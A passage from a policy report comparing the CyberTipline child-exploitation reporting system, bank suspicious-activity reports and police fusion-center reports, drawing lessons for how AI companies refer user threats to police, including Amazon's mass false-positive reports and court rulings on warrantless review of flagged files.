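| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
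| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Left open |

*CA11* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning. The judges thought that Google's computer had only saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. Their test was whether there was "virtual certainty" that police would learn nothing else significant by opening the file. Courts that disagree compare a digital file to a sealed envelope, whose contents are unknown until a person opens it. They add that privacy rights are personal, so a Google employee who once viewed somebody else's copy has not searched this user's file.

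The Eleventh Circuit's argument is strong when two files are identical but much weaker when the software accepts approximate matches. Google's video tool can flag a video if any part of it resembles a known one, even if it has been edited. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the doctrine to an inexact match, and it declined to do so itself. The defendant in the Wisconsin case has asked the US Supreme Court to settle the wider question, and the docket for his petition, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), lists it for the justices' conference of 28 September.

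Courts may still allow the evidence when a defendant wins this argument. The detective in Johnson's case had opened three or four videos before asking for a warrant. A magistrate judge then told him he did not need one, and the appeals court let the evidence stand because he had relied on that advice in good faith. The Second and Fourth Circuits also allowed the evidence in their cases, as Independent Women points out in *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (2026), an opinion piece calling for a Supreme Court ruling.

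However, uncertainty about whether they need a warrant takes up police time. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a detective who gets a warrant to be on the safe side, then finds that the file is a tasteless meme the office has seen hundreds of times. Police may also need a warrant to read an attached chat log that none of the reporting company's staff have read. An AI company can probably avoid this by having a reviewer read the conversation before reporting it, although police may still need a warrant for any parts the reviewer skipped.

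### Reports that look the same

The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people from technology companies, police forces and civil society, and spent three days at NCMEC. They concluded that officers struggled both with the number of reports and with deciding which to investigate first. For example, two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded a single abuse image, and an officer could not tell from the reports that only one would lead to someone who was abusing a child.

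A separate source could help most in a case like this. Grossman and colleagues suggest checking whether the uploader's IP address has also shared abuse material on peer-to-peer networks, where people exchange files directly. A match would independently corroborate the report because it would come from different activity on a different network. They do not measure how often such a check would find a match.

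They also describe a detective who spends half an hour on a report about a user called "bobthecat4" before remembering a "bobthecat3" from another platform, whose case has already gone to local police. NCMEC had begun to link reports with similar identifiers, but only for some kinds of identifier. Police forces view the reports in different case-management programs, and some might not display the link. As in Southport, the officer deciding what to do might not see a connection that another organisation had already made.

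The researchers blamed many weak reports on companies that would not spend engineering time on filling in the form properly, and on high staff turnover. NCMEC also had difficulties, including losing engineers to better-paid jobs in industry. Interviews are good evidence of how officers experience the system, but they can't show what share of reports is useless.

Companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and the study found that police often asked for more information after the company had deleted it. The REPORT Act has since extended the period to a year.

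### How many reports police can use

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to consider investigating, usually including details of the user, the images and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little information, has no apparent connection to child exploitation, or concerns an image that many people are sharing as a joke or out of outrage. Some police agencies choose not to receive informational reports.

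| Year | Informational reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | 37% |
| 2022 | 15 million | 51% |
| 2023 | 18 million | 50% |
| 2024 | 4.6 million | 22% |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | about 21% |

Most of the fall in 2024 came from a change in counting rather than an improvement in quality. NCMEC and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began to bundle certain informational reports. NCMEC estimates that the share would otherwise have been 46%. Bundling leaves officers with fewer duplicates to close, but it adds no information to each report. The 2025 share is approximate because NCMEC also counts 18.8 million referrals, and the two categories together exceed the 21.3 million reports it received.

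Reports have become worse by another measure, the share for which NCMEC could not work out which police force should receive them. This share was about 4% from 2021 to 2023. For companies' reports, it rose to more than 8% in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025. Amazon's AI division accounts for about half of the 2025 figure.

Companies sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise to the new reporting duty under the REPORT Act. NCMEC also received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on trafficking and enticement, and police could not pursue many of them. Meta replied that the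 facts were more nuanced than NCMEC's letter suggested.

Experience with enticement reports is more relevant to threats of violence than the older reporting of known images, because a company has to interpret a conversation and decide what somebody intends. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged more than 80% of those impossible to act on. Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports, so the share among all its reports could be lower.

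A company may send a weak report even when it has the information for a better one. More than 90% of the 135,000 or so reports from X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were originally unusable because they contained so little information about the user. After NCMEC raised the problem with X.AI's staff and then with its sister company X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details, including locations. It had evidently had those details all along. X.AI was one of four AI businesses on NCMEC's list of 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly did not show where the offence took place. The others were Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

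In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned eight large companies about their reporting. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had taken substantive measures to improve it, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Grindr, for example, had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data. The summary mostly lists changes in procedure and gives no new figure for the share of reports that police can use.

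### Amazon's million false reports

NCMEC linked 1.5 million of its 2025 reports to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them, none of which police could act on. Amazon scanned pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and its software reported anything that seemed to match known abuse material.

Amazon later had people check the results. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 detections were false positives. Only 4,376 were abuse material, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

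The errors came from the way the software compared files. The strictest kind of hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, so a match means that two files are identical. Other hashes give similar values to pictures that look alike, so software can catch cropped or resized copies. The company must then decide how similar two values must be to count as a match. A loose threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

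Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of them. Abuse material was much rarer still, so the precision was only 0.4%. The imaginary violence flag in the worked calculation had a similar precision, 0.5%, for the same reason.

A loose threshold made sense for cleaning training data, because Amazon loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions, but it was a poor basis for a report to the authorities. Amazon used the same automated result for both, although its photo-storage service already had people verify matches.

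NCMEC could not have caught the mistake by itself. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC complained that the reports included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC told her in January 2026 that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon said that month that it lacked the data needed for an actionable report, but by April it had found web addresses for some of the confirmed material and given them to NCMEC. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the source address and the file.

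These false reports named no suspects, so they did less harm than they might have. No officer could have visited an innocent person because of them. Retracting a million reports that named users would be much harder, because police forces might already have copied the names into their own files.

### One box for many things

Amazon's reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. According to the technical instructions, ticking it means that someone believes the file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies also tick it when they find real abuse images in training data, or when a user asks a chatbot for illegal images or uploads them with a prompt. A company can explain which it means in a free-text field, but one that sends hundreds of thousands of automated reports may leave the field empty.

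In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. It later said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material, which means that at least 78% of the total did not. In the meantime, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending so little information and NCMEC for keeping an ambiguous form. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting systems, but that reports would still be limited by the information companies chose to give.

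NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest of the 2025 reports. More than 145,000 involved users who used AI tools to engage with or alter an abuse file without a text prompt. About 30,000 involved attempts to generate abuse material by uploading a file with a prompt, and 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 133,000 lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine AI's role. Without Amazon's retracted reports, the total falls from 1.5 million to about 400,000.

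Companies also overlook AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-made, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. Police need to know whether an image is real, because a real photograph may show a child in danger whom they have not yet found. Officers cannot safely rely on the AI box, whether it is ticked or blank.

OpenAI's reports are a better guide than Amazon's to what people do with chatbots. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, or about one each. That was roughly two-thirds more than the approximately 75,000 reports it sent in the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse. OpenAI does not publish the share of its reports that proved correct. It is not on NCMEC's list of poor reporters, so at least half of its 2025 reports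 contained enough information to show where the user was.

### Half of the reports to Germany

German figures give a rare view of what happens after a report reaches the police. The federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 106,353 of them (52%) described a possible crime under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendlichen 2024* (2025), an official press release. A document from the German parliament, the Bundestag (2025), gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023. That is 50% of the 180,287 reports the BKA received that year.

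The other half were not necessarily mistakes, since a picture may be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, or a report may describe something suspicious that is not a crime. Still, BKA staff had to sort through nearly 100,000 reports in 2024 that could not lead to a German prosecution, and each may have exposed a user's private files or messages to the police.

According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the agency had forwarded cases to the German states about 16,000 times. One case may combine many reports about the same person, so police did not necessarily drop the other 90,000 reports. Münch also said that police identified a suspect from 75% of leads, and that he expected this to rise to 95% if internet companies had to keep IP address records for three months.

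Convictions are harder to count. In September, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions, in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD party. Without those numbers, the 52% shows only the share of reports that pass a first legal check.

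The reports have kept coming even though the EU law that permitted companies to scan private messages voluntarily has expired. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 a month and concluded that the law's expiry had changed nothing. That conclusion may be too strong, since the monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000.

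### Rescued children and wrongly accused parents

Nearly everyone who works with the CyberTipline wants to keep it, despite its faults. The Stanford researchers' interviewees were glad it existed, and the study concludes that it leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders. In 2025 it received more than 800 reports in which an offender had travelled to meet a child. It also received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion, in which criminals obtain a nude picture and threaten to share it unless the victim pays. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have killed themselves after being extorted in this way. A sextortion report can be valuable even if police never catch the criminal, because a local officer can reach the child and the family in time to help.

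Nobody has published a national count of the arrests and rescues that came from these reports, so we can't compare that count with the number of false or useless reports. The Stanford researchers urged NCMEC and the task forces to let outsiders study the connection between reports and these outcomes.

False reports can do serious harm. In 2022, Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times two American fathers who had photographed their small sons' genitals because medical staff needed to see an infection or swelling. The pictures were new, so they could not have matched a database of known images. Google used software that tries to recognise abuse in previously unreported pictures, and it closed both accounts and reported the men.

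Human review did not prevent the mistake, since a reviewer who sees only the picture may not know that a nurse asked for it. In San Francisco, police obtained a warrant for one father's searches, location history, messages and photographs before deciding that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address, both provided by Google, no longer worked. In Houston, a detective quickly cleared the other father after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. Google did not restore either man's account.

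## Suspicious-activity reports from banks

American banks' warnings about their customers go into a database run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. An investigator may come across a report there years later while working on another case. The CyberTipline, by contrast, sends most of its reports to a particular police force, which has to decide whether to investigate. Through the FinCEN database, the government has been combining private companies' warnings with its own investigations for about 30 years.

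### What a bank must report

A 1992 law allowed the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions. In 1996 FinCEN issued a rule that gave banks a single form and filing point and put their reports in one database. The current rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions of at least $5,000, individually or combined. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report (a bank SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if it can find no reasonable explanation for a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer. A customer can therefore enter the database because of an unusual transaction, even if nobody suspects a particular crime.

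Banks must file a separate, routine report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. One common way of evading the rules is to split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid this report. This is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the customer earned the money honestly.

The bank has 30 days to file a SAR, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must also call the police if something needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering. A 30-day deadline suits a financial investigation that may last years, but it would be too slow for most of the threats that AI companies refer to the police.

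The form includes a narrative in which the bank explains what happened and why it seemed suspicious. The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to law enforcement agencies that ask. An investigator who doubts a three-year-old SAR can therefore check the evidence, whereas OpenAI may have deleted the conversation behind an old referral.

Banks also have to verify their customers' identities, so a SAR usually contains better identifying details than a chatbot account does.

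The rule protects a bank from being sued over a SAR or for not telling the customer about one. It also forbids the bank from revealing that the SAR exists. If a court orders a bank to produce one in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN.

### How investigators search the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 63.9 million searches of its data in the year to September 2025. Staff at 464 agencies made about 2.5 million of them with FinCEN's search tool. The other 96% took place in the systems of certain federal agencies, which can download the reports and combine them with their own records.

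The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied cash reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). It found that investigators typically search for a suspect's name, date of birth or other identifying details. Most agencies search SARs, cash reports and other filings at once. They mainly want to confirm what they know about someone already under investigation, or to find new leads such as an unknown bank account.

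A suspicious-activity report can be good corroboration. Suppose that in 2021 a bank reports a shopkeeper's unexplained cash deposits, and nobody acts on the report. Four years later, police arrest a drug dealer who has the shopkeeper's number in his phone. The bank knew nothing about the dealer, so its report and the phone are independent pieces of evidence.

Reports from two banks are not always independent. A US law lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and more than 65,000 suspicious-activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. Sharing can prevent mistakes, because a second bank may know of an innocent explanation. But if one bank's suspicion leads another to file, an investigator may find two SARs based on the same observation.

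Searches also turn up the wrong people. GAO found that agencies had accessed 52% of the cash reports naming more than 50 parties in a single year, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports. Long reports contain more names for a search to match, and some officials told GAO that these reports tend to produce false positives.

### Canada's alternative

Canada puts an agency between the banks and the police. Banks send suspicious-transaction reports to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre (FINTRAC), and police cannot search its database. FINTRAC's analysts look for connections between reports, and must disclose names and transaction details to police if they have reasonable grounds to suspect the information would be relevant to investigating or prosecuting money laundering, terrorist financing or a few other offences.

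This protects customers whose unusual transactions turn out to be innocent, because an officer who looks them up for an unrelated reason will not find the bank's report. After 15 years, FINTRAC must also destroy any report it has never disclosed.

The disadvantage is that FINTRAC's analysts have to judge what would be relevant to the police without seeing police files. Police can help by sending FINTRAC information about people they are investigating, but only if they already have a suspect. In 2022 a public inquiry in British Columbia led by Austin Cullen criticised how little reached the police. FINTRAC had received more than 31 million reports in 2019–20 and sent law enforcement agencies 2,057 packages of intelligence. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because most of the reports were routine ones about large transfers and cash payments, and one package can draw on many reports.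 Some people have proposed a similar body for warnings from AI companies, which would have the same disadvantage.

### How many reports, and who uses them

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also uses FinCEN data, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The three-month offset between the fiscal and calendar years cannot explain such a large gap, so the two totals probably count reports differently. On either count, filings have grown quickly since 2019, when there were a little over 2.3 million, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022).

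The best-known estimate of how many suspicious-activity reports (SARs) are useful comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group for large banks. Its survey found that participating banks filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017, and that only about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in a low figure. A more serious problem is that a bank knows a report was used only if an investigator contacts it. If a detective gets what she needs by reading a SAR in the database, the bank will never hear about it.

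CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, says that law enforcement uses less than 6% of SARs and cash reports. GAO calculated a similar figure, but for cash reports alone: agencies accessed 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. Cash reports mostly describe lawful business, so the percentage for SARs could be much higher.

The tax authority's criminal investigators provide better evidence, because they record how their cases begin. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of their new investigations started with a report from a financial institution or another business covered by the same law, and about nine in ten of those reports were SARs. But 88.6% of new investigations had at least one such report on the main suspect, and about four-fifths of these involved a SAR. So a SAR started roughly one case in ten, while about seven in ten had a SAR on the main suspect. Counting only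 the cases that SARs started would miss most of the cases where they could have helped.

Suspicious-activity reports (SARs) may have helped, but the figures do not show that they did. Tax investigators pursue people with unusual finances, who are likely to have attracted a bank's attention anyway. Nobody has published the share of honest taxpayers with similar finances who also have a SAR, and without it we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. Studies of past attackers were hard to use because they lacked the same kind of comparison.

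SARs also seem less relevant to violence than to financial crime. FinCEN reports that 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised drug crime programme had links to SARs or cash reports, compared with 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. Police who search bank reports after an AI company's warning should therefore expect to find nothing in most cases.

### Why the value is hard to prove

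Agencies still use old reports, though less often. GAO found that agencies had accessed 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine. These percentages cover reports from different years, but they suggest that about a quarter of the use comes after the third year. A bank that judged its reports by the response in the first few months would miss this later use.

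To get better evidence, Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring the Justice Department to report every year on how often banks' reports led to arrests, convictions and other results. The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the newly required statistics because the agencies it asked had not supplied them.

Officials gave GAO several reasons. They may read more than 100 reports in one investigation and find only some of them useful, and their case-management systems don't record which report led to which piece of evidence. They also had no agreed definition of "using" a report. Because the reports are secret, prosecutors avoid citing them in court filings, which leaves no public record of their use. The problem is also partly one of resources. Secret Service officials said they could identify the outcomes of cases that used the reports, but had not done so routinely.

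FinCEN relies partly on surveys of its users. In the latest, 91% of respondents said the data gave them new information. But satisfied users may be more likely to answer, and GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2% to 10% between 2018 and 2022. GAO also asked the Justice Department to develop government-wide data on the results of money-laundering investigations. The department gave much of that work to its Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, but shut them down in 2025.

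Tracking what happens to AI companies' referrals would be far easier while there are only hundreds of them. Police would have to start recording outcomes before the number of referrals grows.

### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for the rise in SARs in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper. He argued that large fines for missing a crime can make banks report so many weak suspicions that the authorities catch fewer criminals.

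In his model, a bank knows more about its customers than the government does but is never certain who is laundering money. The government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but it does not punish poor reports. It also cannot check afterwards how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time. The agency that receives the reports has limited capacity and cannot easily tell strong suspicions from weak ones.

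A simplified version shows how this works. The bank will report a transaction if the fine it expects for staying silent is greater than the cost of a report:

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

Suppose the fine is $1 million, the authorities discover one in ten of the crimes a bank doesn't report, and each report costs $1,000. The expected fine for not reporting a transaction that is definitely criminal is $100,000, so the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.1% chance. The table adds invented numbers of reports and assumes the agency can investigate only 100 of them and has to pick at random.

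| Fine | Cost of a report | Bank reports above | Reports | Criminal cases reported | Criminal cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | 1% | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| $10 million | $1,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | 1% | 200 | 40 | 20 |

When the fine is higher, the bank reports ten more criminals, but the agency finds far fewer. In the extreme case, a bank that reported every transaction would give the agency as little information as a bank that reported none.

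Takáts suggested lowering the fines or charging banks for each report. Lower fines might lead a bank to stop looking for crime, because monitoring is expensive. A fee avoids this problem. In the last row of the table, the bank still faces a $10 million fine if it misses a crime, but a $9,000 fee for each report, on top of its own costs, leads it to hold back the weakest ones.

For FinCEN's database, the model's weakest assumption is that the agency cannot sort the reports. An investigator who searches for one person's name does not have to read millions of reports about other people, and a weak report may become useful when she has other evidence. A fee would also discourage banks from filing some of these potentially useful reports. The model applies better where somebody has to read every report as it arrives, as police do with referrals from AI companies. Over-reporting could therefore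 harm that system at much lower volumes.

### Evidence for the model

Takáts pointed out that American fines and SARs both rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits his theory, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, including a change of priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

Tax investigators told GAO that 13% of their cases in fiscal 2020 and 2021 began with reports from financial institutions and other businesses. By 2025 the share was slightly lower, even though the number of SARs had grown by well over half since 2019. The share might have risen if the additional reports had been as informative as the old ones. But an agency with a fixed number of investigators can open only a limited number of cases, however good the reports are.

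An attorney at the law firm Adams & Reese who previously worked with SARs similarly recalls that many described unusual but lawful conduct, with little to connect it to a suspected crime, and that some did not need to be filed.

The fines are large enough to worry a bank. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. But reports are also expensive to prepare. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks spent an average of 21.4 hours on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of about two. If the banks are right, they already pay something like the fee Takáts recommended, and they still file millions of reports. Staff costs may not discourage weak reports as well as a fee would, though, because a bank can cut those costs by automating the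 work or writing less.

The evidence that banks report partly to protect themselves is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the theory, that this makes the authorities catch fewer criminals. Testing the second claim in the United States would require comparing how useful a bank's reports were to investigators before and after a large fine, and the agencies do not collect that information. Amazon's million mistaken reports to the CyberTipline show that over-reporting can also happen for reasons other than fines for failing to report.

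### What happens to the customer

The subject of a SAR has almost no way to find out about it, and so cannot correct a mistake. People whom TransUnion wrongly matched to a terrorist list could discover the alert by requesting their credit file. A bank customer has no similar way to check, and the rule also forbids government officials to reveal a SAR for use in a private lawsuit. Secrecy is justified at first because a money launderer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy evidence. That reason weakens with time, but the rule sets no date after which a bank may tell an innocent customer.

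The customer may notice only that the bank has closed the account. The SAR rule does not require banks to close accounts, but a bank that has reported someone repeatedly may decide that keeping the customer is not worth the risk of a fine. In 2023 The New York Times described people and small businesses whose banks had closed their accounts with little warning and would not say why. A sudden closure can leave someone unable to pay rent or employees. Outsiders cannot tell how many closures follow a SAR, because the law forbids banks from giving that as the reason.

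Closing an account may not help investigators either, because the customer can go to another bank, which has to notice the same behaviour from the beginning. OpenAI had a similar problem when it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar but failed to notice her second account.

Regulators have eased the secrecy a little. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* reports that FinCEN and other agencies have confirmed that a bank may talk to a customer about possible fraud without revealing that it has filed a suspicious-activity report (SAR). This should help scam victims, whose own payments may have triggered the SAR. A wrongly suspected customer also gets a chance to explain, but has no right to have the SAR withdrawn.

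### Attempts to cut low-value reports

In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to correct several bank practices that went beyond what the law required. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR; the bank must have some reason to suspect that the customer is structuring, or arranging transactions to avoid the cash report. This could make a real difference because GAO found that financial institutions had reported structuring more than 900,000 times a year.

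Banks also do not have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that they report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a requirement to keep checking. Banks do not have to document a decision not to file, either. Before this clarification, a cautious bank might have found it safer to file a weak report than to explain to an examiner why it had not filed. FinCEN stresses that none of these answers changes the law, which is good evidence that banks had been doing unnecessary work because they feared regulators.

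In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which has not yet been adopted. Under the proposal, banks would concentrate on their highest risks. Once a bank had properly set up an anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme, and only after consulting FinCEN. In Takáts's model, this would lower the expected fine. It would not change the SAR rule itself, but the consultancy K2 Integrity lists revised reporting requirements among the reforms still to come. In October, Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that people disagree about whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

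The proposal also aims for reports that are "highly useful" to the authorities. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects that a bank can control the quality of its monitoring and reporting, but not whether an investigator uses a SAR well or whether the report proves valuable months later. The objection is fair, and it would be more reasonable to judge banks on whether their reports identify the customer, explain the suspicion and include enough detail to check it.

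Congress is considering a simpler approach, which is to raise the dollar thresholds for reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes the STREAMLINE Act, which would raise the threshold for certain SARs from $5,000 to $10,000 and the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. Senators introduced the bill in October 2025, and BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee. A higher threshold is easy to apply, and inflation has made the old ones much stricter than Congress and the Treasury intended. But the amount of money is a poor guide to danger, particularly for violence, since most rifles cost far less than $5,000.

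## Fusion centers and police reports of suspicious behaviour

American police report suspicious behaviour as well as crimes. An officer who hears that a stranger has been photographing a power station can write a report, known as a police SAR, and send it to a fusion center. Fusion centers are state or regional offices that pool information from police, federal agencies and private organisations. Police SARs describe what people do and say, unlike the reports of the same name that banks file about how people move money. Fusion centers also handle threats that technology companies find online, and by 2021 at least one was checking those threats against police records.

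### What fusion centers do

The 9/11 Commission found that different federal agencies had held information about the hijackers and failed to combine it. State and local governments then opened fusion centers, with federal money and staff, so that police and federal agencies could compare what they knew. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC) says it is one of 80 in the country.

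Fusion centers have always dealt with more than terrorism. The board of a regional drug-enforcement programme founded the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC) in 2007. NCRIC's director told the January 6 Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that he had worked mainly on major narcotics cases before joining the fusion-center network. The Intercept (2020) reported that NCRIC also shares information with Silicon Valley companies, monitors social media for local police and helps them get into locked phones. The report drew on 19 gigabytes of documents that a hacker had taken from the center's poorly secured website, so pooling information also creates an attractive target for hackers.

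The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Preliminary Recommendation for the Development of a Framework* lists the records a center needs to assess an online threat. These include the national crime database, criminal histories, gun registrations where these exist, and calls for service (requests for police to attend an incident). An analyst with this access could find an arrest in one county and a series of emergency calls in another without phoning each police force.

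### From an observation to a shared file

Police SARs follow common rules under the Nationwide Suspicious Activity Reporting Initiative, which the federal government launched in 2007. Suppose a guard at a reservoir tells an officer that a man has twice photographed the locks on a gate. The officer writes this down, with the man's number plate, and sends it to the fusion center. According to Courthouse News, an analyst there decides whether the man's conduct fits one of 16 defined behaviours and has a potential link to terrorism. If so, the analyst shares the report through eGuardian, an FBI system open to other law enforcement agencies. FBI agents may then question the man, and an officer in another state who later checks his name may find the report.

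Some of the listed behaviours, such as sabotage, are crimes. Others, including photography and asking about a building's security, are usually lawful, so much depends on the analyst's judgement. The list also includes threats, so a message to a chatbot could qualify if it seemed connected to terrorism. Companies can also submit reports, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Gill v. DOJ*, an account by lawyers who challenged the system, says the government trains private entities as well as police to do so.

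If a guard at a second reservoir later reports the same man, an analyst can match the two reports. The second report corroborates the first less strongly if the guard had already seen a police bulletin with the man's picture.

The rules on deletion are less clear. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has said that federal databases can hold a police suspicious activity report for up to 30 years. Tips that people send directly to the FBI's national call centre go into another system, which, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance paper, keeps all of them. A person who persuades a fusion center to delete a mistaken report may therefore still appear in a federal file.

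### Reasonable suspicion and "reasonably indicative"

Criminal-intelligence files are subject to stricter rules under 28 CFR Part 23 if police run the system with money from a 1968 crime-control law. NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* reproduces the text. Police may keep information about someone only if they have reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and if the information is relevant to that crime. Reasonable suspicion requires enough facts for a trained officer to see "a reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable crime. Police may not record political, religious or social views unless the information directly relates to criminal conduct and they reasonably suspect the person is involved in that conduct.

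Part 23 also contains safeguards that would suit AI companies' referrals. Police must label each entry with the agency that submitted it and the level of confidence in it, and record who receives it and why. They must destroy misleading or obsolete information and tell other agencies about corrections. At least every five years, a reviewer must check whether each entry still qualifies, and sign and explain any decision to keep it. If police also named the company whose warning led to each entry, officers could spot circular reporting more easily.

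A police SAR has to meet a lower standard. The behaviour must be "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning associated with terrorism". An analyst might share the report about the reservoir because photographing locks could be preparation for an attack, even though no officer has enough facts to suspect the photographer of a crime.

Five US citizens challenged this standard in July 2014 in *Gill v. Department of Justice*. ACLU's *Gill v. DOJ* says that information about them had entered counterterrorism databases because of lawful conduct. Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam, learned that police in Chico, California, had reported him after seeing what looked like a page about video games on his computer. Another plaintiff, the photographer James Prigoff, had tried to take pictures of a painted gas tank in Boston. Courthouse News reported that, according to the lawsuit, FBI agents came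 to his home months later and questioned a neighbour. Prigoff's trip was in 2004, before the national initiative existed, so his case is better evidence of what a report can lead to than of how the 2015 version of the standard worked.

The plaintiffs argued that the government was letting police collect what Part 23 prohibited and should have consulted the public first. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gill v. Department of Justice*, District Judge Richard Seeborg saw the difference between the two tests as the central issue. He ruled for the government in March 2017, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision in January 2019.

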